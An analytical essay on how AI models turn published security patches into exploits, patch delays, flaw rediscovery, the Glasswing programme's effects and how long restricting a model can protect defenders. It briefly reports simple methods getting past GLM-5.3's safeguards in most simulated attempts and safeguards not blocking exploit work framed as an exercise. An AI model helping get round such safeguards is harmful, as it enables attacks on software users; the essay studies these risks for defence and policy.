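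The Firefox test used 18 fixes to the component that runs code in web pages. Each model got the code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the component from before and after the fix, but no description of the flaw and no internet access. The model first had to crash the unpatched version without crashing the patched one, and then build an exploit that read a secret from a file it could not normally access.

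The Windows test used 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models had only what an attacker would have on the day of the patch, which did not include source code. A model succeeded if it went from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

| | Firefox, 18 patches | Windows, 21 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: crashes | 14 | 18 |
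| Mythos Preview: working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time until the last of those exploits | About 12 hours | Within 18 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8: crashes | 11 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8: working exploits | 2 | 0 |

The 18-hour figure comes from SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Among the other public models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each built one Firefox exploit, and none succeeded on Windows. Xiao and colleagues had switched off the public models' safeguards, so ordinary customers probably got less help than these results suggest.

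Each exploit was only part of an attack. The Firefox test covered one component running by itself, and an attacker would normally need another flaw to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows flaws work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. An attacker would also have to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection.

The reported times also favour the model. Xiao and colleagues ran each task three times and counted the fastest success, so matching their totals would require running all the attempts at once. They write that one person could now turn a month of patches into exploits "in a single afternoon", which is faster than their own results show. But even if the work took three days, most users would not have updated by then.

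### How long updates take

For the Firefox fixes in the study, the median wait between a public fix and the release containing it was 19 days. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour. If an attacker had started when Mozilla published that fix, the exploit would have been ready 18 days before users could install the new version.

Windows users can install a patch on the day it becomes public, but many don't. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates companies' computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of those computers and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this fast. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* draws on more than a billion repair records for flaws in CISA's catalogue, from over 10,000 organisations. The share of critical flaws still open after seven days rose from 56% to 63%, according to a summary by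 Fixed Intel, while the volume of flaws grew 6.5-fold. Qualys sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it benefits from alarming figures, but organisations that use such tools probably patch faster than those that don't.

Many organisations choose which patches to install first by how likely attackers are to use the flaw. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and used one rated "Exploitation Unlikely" to gain complete control of the machine. Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft calibrates its ratings to human researchers and may have to change them.

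The single exploit is better evidence for this than the 13 crashes, because many crashes never lead to an exploit. One success in a laboratory doesn't prove the rating wrong, since Microsoft was predicting what attackers would do. But its prediction depends partly on how much work an exploit takes, and old estimates of that work are unreliable now that a model can do it for about $2,000. An administrator who postpones patches for vulnerabilities rated unlikely to be exploited is still relying on those estimates.

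### Epoch AI's test of an open-weight model

In June, only vetted organisations could use the model with the best results, but by autumn anyone could download a model that attacked a complete browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3 on six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model could use only information that was public when that version came out.

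Epoch AI told GLM-5.3 to look for fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, but the model recognised which ones concerned security, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). For all six browser versions, the model built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened it. The fastest attempt took 12 of the allowed 48 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000. No provider's safeguards blocked the work, which Epoch AI had presented as a security exercise.

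The $1,000 does not include preparation costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic offline test environment. An attacker would also pay some of that, but could reuse the setup for each new version.

To attack the most recent versions, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw again in every attempt. The results therefore reflect skill at discovering flaws as well as at learning from patches. Mozilla fixed the second flaw on 27 October, and Ament and colleagues expect this to make later attacks harder.

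Similar attacks on Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues warn that this does not show Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. *Patch2Vuln* (2026), an academic test on updates to Linux programs, had weaker results than Anthropic's or Epoch AI's. Without source code, its AI agent located 10 of 20 security fixes and built no working exploit. How much an attacker can learn from a patch appears to depend on the software and on the model used to analyze it.

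### Whether real attackers have become faster

Google's analysts found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means attacks began before the patch.

The average time from patch to first attack can be negative even when users have time to install most patches. Suppose attackers use one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others three days after their patches. The average is −7.3 days, although users had three days to update for nine of the ten flaws. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, object to averages that mix zero-days, which are exploited before a patch, with N-days, which are exploited after one. Faster installation can't stop an attack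 that comes before the patch, so only the N-days show how quickly users need to act.

Another Google analysis looked at flaws that attackers exploited only after disclosure. Attackers used 12% of them within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, as Gerlach (2026) notes in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*. A company whose last computers restart on day 11 would finish patching too late for roughly a third of these flaws if attackers targeted it early.

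AI can't explain most of this trend. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) states that Google's Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

The most dramatic figures come from a website named the Zero Day Clock, which measures the time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation. These are from Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*:

| Year in the CVE identifier | Exploited flaws counted | Median days to exploitation | Exploited on or before the day of disclosure |
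|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 54% |
| 2026, part of the year | 44 | 0 | 68% |

The dataset covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, about 1.5% of all CVEs. A median of zero therefore doesn't mean that attackers use a typical flaw on the day it becomes public.

A bigger problem is that hardly anyone catalogued exploitation in 2018, as Jericho (2026), a blogger who works on the commercial database VulnDB, points out in the critique *Zero Day Clock*. CISA's catalogue opened in November 2021 with 287 flaws on its first day. A flaw that attackers used within a week in 2018 appears to have taken them more than three years to exploit if its only recorded date is that first listing. The Clock uses a second database to find earlier dates for old flaws, but it can't recover dates that nobody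 wrote down. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found the same weakness in their own collection, where 1,041 of 3,756 exploitation dates fell on days when a catalogue added flaws in bulk.

Disclosure dates are unreliable too. The Clock uses the day a flaw appears in the National Vulnerability Database, which is on average 15 days after its disclosure, according to Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps*. An attack five days after the real disclosure could therefore count as a zero-day. This may be one reason the Clock listed 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB only 89. Jericho also noticed that the Clock's site defined its measure in two ways, one ending with a confirmed attack and the other with an available exploit.

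Data for recent years are also incomplete, because nobody can yet count a flaw from 2026 that attackers first use in 2029. Missing these later attacks can make the average time from disclosure to first attack negative. If attackers use two flaws ten days before disclosure and a third 400 days after, the average is 127 days, but until the third attack happens it is −10 days. Gerlach, whose company sells security testing, accepts that the data are incomplete but wrongly argues that this can't produce a negative average, such as the −23 hours he quotes for 2026.

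These errors make the early times too long and the recent ones too short, so part of the Clock's fall from 771 days to zero comes from record-keeping. Google's separate figures also fell, so attackers probably did speed up, though by less than the Clock suggests. The interval that matters most for updates is especially hard to measure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could determine the patch date for only 15.7% of the exploited flaws they studied.

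### What more patches mean for a release decision

When defenders use a restricted model to find and fix flaws, each patch creates a new N-day (a publicly known flaw) for everyone who hasn't installed it. In *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, Jericho (2026) argues that organisations already can't keep up with patching and that many attackers rely on published flaws. On this view, even 25% more disclosures could do organisations as much harm as good.

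An invented example shows when publishing a patch could do more harm than good. Suppose 1,000 clinics run a program called Carrel, and attackers who learn of a flaw in it attack every clinic still exposed. Attackers have a 5% chance of finding the flaw by themselves within a year while capable models are restricted, and a 50% chance once such models are public. If the maintainers publish a patch, attackers are certain to learn of the flaw.

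| Expected number of clinics attacked | No patch | Patch, 20% of clinics not updated in time | Patch, 2% not updated in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models restricted | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Capable models public | 500 | 200 | 20 |

If clinics update slowly, publishing the patch quadruples the expected attacks while models are restricted, but more than halves them once models are public. Other developers will eventually release capable models, so leaving flaws unpatched won't work in the long term. The best result comes from patching early and having nearly every clinic update before attacks begin. Restricting models can give clinics more time to update, because attackers without a capable model need longer to turn a patch into an exploit.

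Real attackers exploit far fewer flaws than the example assumes. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The Glasswing firms' disclosures of flaws more than doubled, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%.

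So far, the additional patches do not seem to have caused the harm that Jericho feared. But Mosk could not see whether or when users installed them, and Glasswing's large members have more means to distribute updates than volunteer projects do. The harm may also come later, since the spring patches came out before anyone could download GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple methods got past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

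A developer deciding when to widen access to a model should consider how many users run the patched software, as well as how many flaws have patches. Companies that distribute updates automatically can often estimate the number of users who have them. For most open-source software, nobody knows that number, because anyone can copy the code into another product without telling the maintainers.

### How much faster updates could help

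Software makers can shorten both parts of the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and Microsoft releases its most urgent patches outside the monthly schedule, some without requiring a restart. Weekly releases could cut Firefox's median wait from 19 days to less than seven. Ament and colleagues doubt that even weekly releases are fast enough, because GLM-5.3 needed between 12 and 48 hours.

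One recommendation is that maintainers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. For a browser that updates itself, this would remove the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it, leaving only the hours or days before users restart the browser. However, fewer people could check the fix before release. The fix also stops being secret once it ships, because models such as Mythos Preview can work it out from the finished program.

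Automatic updates help much less with equipment that people can't easily restart or replace. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI is particularly worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months. Medical devices and industrial controls may have to wait for a fixed maintenance date. If a hospital services its scanners every spring, it will install a patch from May 2026 in 2027, more than six months after GLM-5.3 became available to download.

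## Whether finding more flaws leaves attackers with fewer

Fixing a flaw prevents attacks only if attackers would otherwise have found it. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how often attackers would have. If attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, defenders can fix thousands and hardly reduce the number attackers have. A head start like Project Glasswing's would then achieve much less than Anthropic hoped.

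### How far the two sides' findings overlap

Suppose a program contains N flaws. Attackers secretly know about 10 of them, and defenders find and fix 100. If both sides find flaws at random, each of the attackers' 10 has a 100/N chance of being among the defenders' 100, so the expected number of attackers' flaws that get fixed is 10 × 100/N, or 1,000/N.

| Flaws in the program | Share that defenders fix | Attackers' flaws that defenders fix | Attackers' flaws left |
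|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 9.9 |

In the smallest program, the defenders' work halves the attackers' stock of flaws. In the largest, the same work has only about a 10% chance of removing even one. Nobody knows how many flaws any large program contains, and programmers add new ones as they change the code. But AI can also increase the number of fixes, and a defender who fixes 5,000 flaws in the largest program would again remove 5 of the attackers' flaws on average.

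But people don't search at random. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) mentions Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that went unnoticed for three years before researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within a few days of each other.

Suppose that only 500 of the 10,000 flaws can be found, because the rest are too obscure. Both sides then draw from the same 500, and the expected overlap is 10 × 100/500 = 2, twenty times the figure for a random search of all 10,000. The overlap therefore depends on how many flaws both sides can find, which may be far fewer than N.

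### Rescorla's doubts

In his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding flaws was worth the effort. He compared two ways a flaw can come to light. In one, a well-meaning researcher reports it, and attacks begin when the patch and description come out. In the other, attackers find it first and use it privately until somebody notices, and then the same public attacks follow.

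Let p be the probability that attackers would find the flaw if the researcher said nothing. Reporting it reduces the expected damage only if

p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

Suppose private attacks would cost $2 million and the attacks after publication $8 million. Reporting the flaw costs $8 million for certain, while staying silent has an expected cost of $10 million multiplied by p, the probability that attackers find the flaw themselves. Reporting is therefore better only if p is above 80%. If automatic updates cut the public damage to $1 million, the threshold falls to 33%. Rescorla noted that faster patching favours disclosure and faster exploit writing counts against it, and AI has since made exploit writing much faster.

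He also thought a company that keeps its source code private might avoid the problem by fixing flaws in routine updates without revealing them to attackers. He was unsure this would work, because attackers were rumoured to study patches. Mythos Preview's results on Windows updates suggest that this approach now mostly fails.

Rescorla then looked for signs that finding flaws was using up the supply, which should make discoveries in a given piece of software rarer as it ages. He grouped 1,391 flaws from a US government database by the year programmers introduced them. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 one showed a clear decline in discoveries. On the reading most favourable to flaw-finding, half of the flaws would be gone after about 2.5 years, but the data were also consistent with no decline. Severe flaws ran out no faster than minor ones.

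This is weak evidence in both directions. Rescorla couldn't measure how hard people were searching, and the rate of discovery can stay steady while the number of remaining flaws shrinks if people search harder every year. In a later dissertation, Ozment found that discoveries in the OpenBSD operating system were becoming less frequent.

Rescorla's low estimate of p also assumed that every remaining flaw was equally likely to be found next. Simon (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a mailing-list reply named after the paper, objected that experience had taught him "very much the opposite", and that the bugs he found were often ones that others were likely to find. Rescorla's paper argues that even if any two researchers would spot the same mistakes on the same page, their findings should be mostly independent because different researchers examine different parts of a program.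 In a later message, which Wash (2004) quotes in the same discussion, Simon suggested that the answer depends on whether enough people are interested in the same code.

### How often people found the same flaw before AI

Later studies tried to measure rediscovery directly.

| Study | Flaws examined | Share that a second party found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft security bulletins, 2002–2004 | Just under 8% |
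| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 serious flaws in Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 serious flaws in Android | 21.9% |
| Ablon and Bogart | A private collection of zero-days, 2002–2016 | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% in 14 years |

Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it before it became public. The rate was 12.7% across all the software they studied, which included Firefox and OpenSSL. Ablon and Bogart's RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, instead checked whether anyone else had found flaws that their holders had kept secret. CyberScoop reported the study's results for the three periods in the table.

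The studies differ partly because they looked in different places. Companies pay for reports of flaws in Chrome and Android, so many people search there. The owners of a private collection probably prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. Neither method detects attackers who find the same flaw and keep it secret, so the true rates are probably higher. Herr and colleagues mention one piece of evidence about a government's collection, a leaked set of American intelligence tools. Attackers had already used one of five serious flaws in the set, and the software's vendor had patched it, but five flaws are too few to give a rate.

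The RAND figures suggest that some flaws are much easier to find than others. If 5.7% of the remaining flaws had come to light each year, 56% would have come to light after 14 years, but only 40% did. The flaws that remained after the early years were apparently harder to find, although the oldest flaws also came from a different period. Rescorla had similarly suspected that people repeatedly find a few obvious flaws and rarely find the many others.

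By Rescorla's rule, these rates are too low to justify reporting most flaws when users update slowly. In the invented example, reporting was justified only if p was above 80% with slow updates, or above 33% with automatic updates. The RAND rate reaches 33% only over many years. Before AI, the benefit of finding a flaw therefore depended heavily on how quickly users installed the fix.

### Why similar models may find the same flaws

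AI may have made those rates out of date. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, wrote that its security team had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day the team also saw a bug reported by two different people, which had never happened before. Willison (2026) quoted the message on 3 April, four days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so most of the people reporting bugs were presumably using public models.

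By May, the Linux kernel's documentation stated that bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed the duplication on different people using the same tools. He considered such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", Tom's Hardware reported.

There are good reasons to expect attackers and defenders who use AI to often find the same flaws. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to look in the same places. Different developers' models also search for similar mistakes, because AI developers have concentrated on memory errors, which are easy to confirm with a crash. Herr and colleagues had already noted that a widely available tool makes rediscovery more likely, since attackers can use it too.

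Some of the duplication would have happened even if everyone searched at random, because a tenfold rise in reports creates about a hundred times as many pairs that could match. According to the kernel's documentation, as reported by Slashdot, most of the bugs sent to the security team are ordinary ones that their finders mistook for security flaws. So although the daily duplicates are strong evidence that rediscovery has become common, they don't show how often people rediscover flaws that an attacker could use.

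Models also miss flaws that others find. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times to get several dozen findings, so two teams with small budgets could easily find different flaws. A Mythos Preview scan of curl led to one confirmed vulnerability in May, and curl's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities.

For a restricted model, the overlap also changes over time. Attackers' current tools can find some of the flaws that Mythos Preview finds, and fixing those helps immediately. Fixing the flaws that are too difficult for those tools prevents few attacks today but could prevent many once attackers have a comparable model, provided that users have installed the patches by then. A low overlap in the first months would therefore not prove that the head start was wasted.

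### What happened at the Glasswing firms

Project Glasswing gave a few companies a much better tool than others could get, so the two groups can be compared. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, used all 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. He matched each flaw to the firm whose product it affects.

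His Glasswing group consists of the twelve launch members and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of home routers. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models in September 2025, so none of them could join. Mosk compared how much each group's disclosures changed from the six months before the launch to the six months after it. Lasting differences between the groups, such as the much smaller size of the Chinese firms, cancel out, but anything else that affected only one group in spring 2026 could still skew the result.

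Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those of flaws that a crash or a crafted input reveals. A backlog of old reports doesn't seem to explain the rise, because the typical time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22. The Glasswing firms' own teams found about 32 flaws per firm per month, up from 4.

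Mosk tested whether something other than the model could have produced this result. China might have tightened its disclosure rules after the launch, which would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison. But Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after April, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. A pretend launch in April 2025 produced no effect, and leaving out any one Glasswing firm made little difference. Other checks gave smaller estimates:

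| Comparison | Rise in the Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms | About 120% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for a separate change from February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | About 40% |

The last two percentages follow from Mosk's logarithmic estimates. Chinese firms also lacked access to Opus 4.6, so part of the 120% may come from that model, which American companies could buy. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms avoids this problem, but it covers only two months after the launch and is statistically less certain. Access to Mythos Preview probably increased disclosures, though perhaps by much less than 120%.

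Individual firms also differ widely from the average. Microsoft went from about 100 flaws a month before the launch to 592 between June and September, and Google went from 70 to 671. The Linux Foundation's number hardly changed. Oracle, which was not a launch member, went from 28 a month to 719 after Anthropic expanded the programme in June. Anthropic has not named the organisations it added, so outsiders can't tell whether Oracle had the model. Mosk therefore ends his comparison with firms that weren't launch members in May.

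None of this evidence yet shows that the supply of flaws is running out. Rescorla treated a falling rate of discovery as the sign of depletion, but Google disclosed more flaws per month in the summer than in April and May. That rise doesn't show that the supply is unlimited, because Google may have searched harder or used better models.

### Fixing speed and outside researchers

The extra discoveries did not measurably slow repairs. Mosk looked at flaws reported to vendors by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports from researchers and records when it passes them on. Glasswing firms took no longer to fix these flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The Linux distributions still typically packaged and shipped fixes to their users within a day.

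These figures cover only flaws that vendors had fixed or disclosed. Anthropic's partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month. Many flaws could therefore still be waiting to be fixed or disclosed, as is the case in open-source software.

The study also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. Many earn bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. None had Mythos Preview, and they had to compete with firms that did. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one who had never worked on it. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws as the other in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Researchers were no more likely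 to stop reporting altogether.

The drop is small in absolute terms, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. For researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, it amounts to about one flaw fewer every two years. Outside reports to the Glasswing firms tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. The established researchers' move still matters for the overlap, because it brings experienced searchers to software that Glasswing did not cover. Attackers can also move to software where flaws are easier to find, so fewer usable flaws in Chrome might mean more attacks on other software. Mosk did not measure whether attackers moved.

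### Whether a smaller share exploited means fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, or about two-thirds. It would be easy to conclude that defenders had got to the flaws first. An invented example shows why the share can't settle this:

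| | Flaws disclosed | Exploited within a month | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Disclosures double, same attacks | 2,000 | 14 | 0.7% |
| Disclosures triple, same attacks | 3,000 | 14 | 0.47% |
| Disclosures double, half the attacks prevented | 2,000 | 7 | 0.35% |

Doubling the disclosures halves the share even if the number of attacks stays the same. Tripling them lowers it by 0.93 points, almost exactly the fall that Mosk found, and total disclosures probably did rise by about that much. The 120% figure gives a small firm's growth the same weight as Google's. An alternative estimate based on raw counts suggests that the group's disclosures roughly tripled relative to the Chinese firms'. The increase in disclosures could therefore explain the whole fall in the share.

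Mosk accepts this and attributes the lower share to dilution. He writes that the evidence does not show that defenders pre-empted attackers by removing flaws the attackers would have used. He warns that thirteen firms are too few for much statistical confidence and calls the fall suggestive.

Mosk counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers were already exploiting it when it became public. The usual sense doesn't require an attack, so his result can sound stronger than it is. The share of zero-days in his sense fell by about 70%, and dilution affects this figure even more directly. Many such flaws become public because somebody notices an attack, whereas a flaw that a company finds by scanning its own code usually has no attack to notice. More scanning therefore lowers the zero-day share even if attackers exploit just as many flaws as before.

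The number of exploited flaws is a better test, and it did not change significantly relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch. If the extra disclosures had been as attractive to attackers as earlier ones, that number should have risen.

But this comparison covers only flaws published up to May, so it includes only two months of data from after the launch. The estimate for flaws exploited within three months is consistent with anything from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%. For attacks that began only after disclosure, which are the ones that publishing more flaws could cause, the range is from a fall of more than three-quarters to almost a tripling.

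EPSS forecasts give some support to a more hopeful reading. On average, newly disclosed Glasswing flaws scored about the same as before. The extra flaws looked as likely to attract attackers as the earlier ones, so attacks should have risen along with disclosures, and there is no sign that they did. However, early EPSS scores rely heavily on a flaw's published details, and attackers may have had more flaws than they had time to use. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, which gives attackers who do have time more to work with.

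Pre-emption would also take time to appear, because before the launch attackers probably already had most of the flaws they would use between April and September. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, in Mosk's sense, so even a large fall would be hard to detect within half a year. The study gives good evidence that companies with a strong model find more real flaws, and some evidence that publishing them did not quickly lead to many more attacks. It doesn't yet show that attackers have fewer flaws to use.

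### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on digital defence, watched for the same effect. As of September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation, although the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

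Three weeks later, the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using tools that let AI agents carry out much of an intrusion. Security professionals had built these tools to test their own defences. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of them, which was also reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

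The two November statements may not conflict. Attackers can use AI more often without exploiting more newly published flaws, because many intrusions don't require such a flaw. The NCSC cited a forgotten key and an unprotected connection to a company's systems, which an AI agent can now find in minutes. It said none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. In several safety tests over the summer, AI models reached real systems mostly in similarly basic ways, such as reusing exposed passwords.

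These attacks are weak evidence of whether restricting Mythos Preview worked. The NCSC linked them largely to cheap open models and to resellers who illegally sell access to commercial ones, and it didn't name a restricted model. The resellers show that access controls can fail, which should concern a company that vets its customers. But nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The current tools are also easy to detect, so investigators may recognise AI more often in these attacks than in stealthier ones.

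The reports show that finding and fixing software flaws would not stop every attack. Even if Google fixed every flaw in Chrome, an attacker with an AI agent could still log in with a password that somebody had left in a public file. AI seems to have removed a shortage of labour for this kind of attacker, since an agent can try many more targets than a person can. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, partly because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to run by themselves.

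### When more discoveries should change the estimate of risk

If a new model finds twice as many flaws as its predecessor in the same code, the developer learns that more flaws can be found than it had thought. Whether this makes a release more dangerous depends mostly on who can use such a model before the flaws are fixed.

The risk estimate should rise if attackers can get the model, or one like it, while most users are still running the faulty versions. It should also rise if repeated searches of the same code, with the same model and budget, keep finding as many serious flaws as before. Defenders would then be fixing only a small share of the flaws, as in the program with 10,000 flaws, and attackers could expect to find many others.

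The estimate should fall if defenders have the model first, users install the fixes, and repeated searches find fewer and fewer flaws. A high rate of rediscovery then helps, because each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that attackers would have found. Until a flaw is fixed, however, a high rate makes it more dangerous, which is a reason for shorter disclosure deadlines.

Given these conditions, Mythos Preview's discoveries probably leave attackers with fewer flaws in some software but not in other software. Browsers that update themselves are the most promising case, because their makers had the model early and can get fixes to most users quickly. In volunteer-run software with thousands of reported flaws and no known patches, the discoveries mainly show how much a capable attacker could find.

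A developer could replace some of this guesswork with a measurement by using the overlap between two searches to estimate how many flaws a model can find. Suppose two teams search a browser separately with the same model, and each finds 100 serious flaws. If 25 of those flaws are the same, the model can find roughly 100 × 100/25, or 400. The teams have found 175 different flaws between them, so fixing those would remove about 44% of the total. If only one flaw is the same, the estimate is 10,000, and fixing all 199 would remove about 2%.

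The method underestimates the total when both teams favour the same easy flaws, so it works best as a lower limit. It also doesn't count flaws that only a better model could find, but a company deciding whether to release this model mainly needs to know how many flaws this model can find. Anthropic has not published its rediscovery figures, so outsiders can't yet do the calculation for the software that Mythos Preview has searched.

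## How long a restriction can protect defenders

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair important software before attackers got a comparable model. Whether that can work depends on how long repairs take and how long attackers have to wait.

### A race over each flaw

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, treat the release decision as a game with three players. A developer moves first and can release its new AI model to everyone at the same time, give it to defenders some weeks before attackers, or withhold it from both. A defender and an attacker then race to use the same flaws, each attempting one step per week.

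The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Shipping always takes one week, and every other step has a fixed chance of success that depends on the AI model:

| Chance of success per week | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Building an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Writing a patch | 24% | 31% |
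| Testing the patch | 29% | 37% |

A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives the average length of each side's task. If both sides have Mythos Preview:

- Attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks
- Defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

The defender is at least as good as the attacker at every step but finishes three weeks later, because a patch takes more steps than an exploit. If the attacker has only the previous model, Opus 4.6, building the exploit takes 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 weeks, and the defender finishes first.

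Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone does not have the same effect. The attacker still needs 11.7 weeks, but the defender now needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.24 + 1/0.29 + 1 ≈ 13.2. The same rates also give the chance that the exploit is ready in an earlier week than the patch:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Chance that the exploit is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 69% |
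| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | 58% |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 45% |

Even when only the defender has the better model, the attacker wins almost half of the races. When the defender wins, many systems are still exposed because users install the patch at a rate of only 11% of systems per week. Landolt and colleagues base this rate on an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. If the patch ships a week and a half before the exploit is ready, only about a sixth of systems have it by then. In this game, a restriction therefore reduces the damage from attacks but does not prevent most of it.

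### The best length for a restriction

The developer in the game also loses something for each week it keeps the model from the public. Landolt and colleagues looked for the delay that best balances this loss against the harm to defenders. With two flaws to fix, the best delay was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release.

For a single flaw, the best delay was much shorter. Landolt and colleagues solved the game 150 times, varying the success rates to reflect uncertainty about them. Giving defenders the model first was the best choice in 95% of these runs. The median delay was 12 weeks, and the middle 80% of results fell between 9 and 15 weeks.

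These lengths depend heavily on the assumed loss from delay. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05 per week, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks through one flaw before anyone has patched it. They had no public data to estimate it from, and a higher value would shorten the best delay. They present the result as support for giving defenders early access, and warn against reading it as a precise number of days.

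The success rates are estimates too. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from published test results, answering as each of five kinds of security expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Answers from one model in five roles may contain the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. The source material also included the Zero Day Clock, whose figures exaggerate how much attackers have sped up.

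The game also covers at most three flaws, because the calculation grows too quickly as flaws are added. By November, maintainers had thousands of reported flaws with no known patch. A maintainer with fifty reports can't start on all of them in the first week, so real defenders are often much slower than the one in the game.

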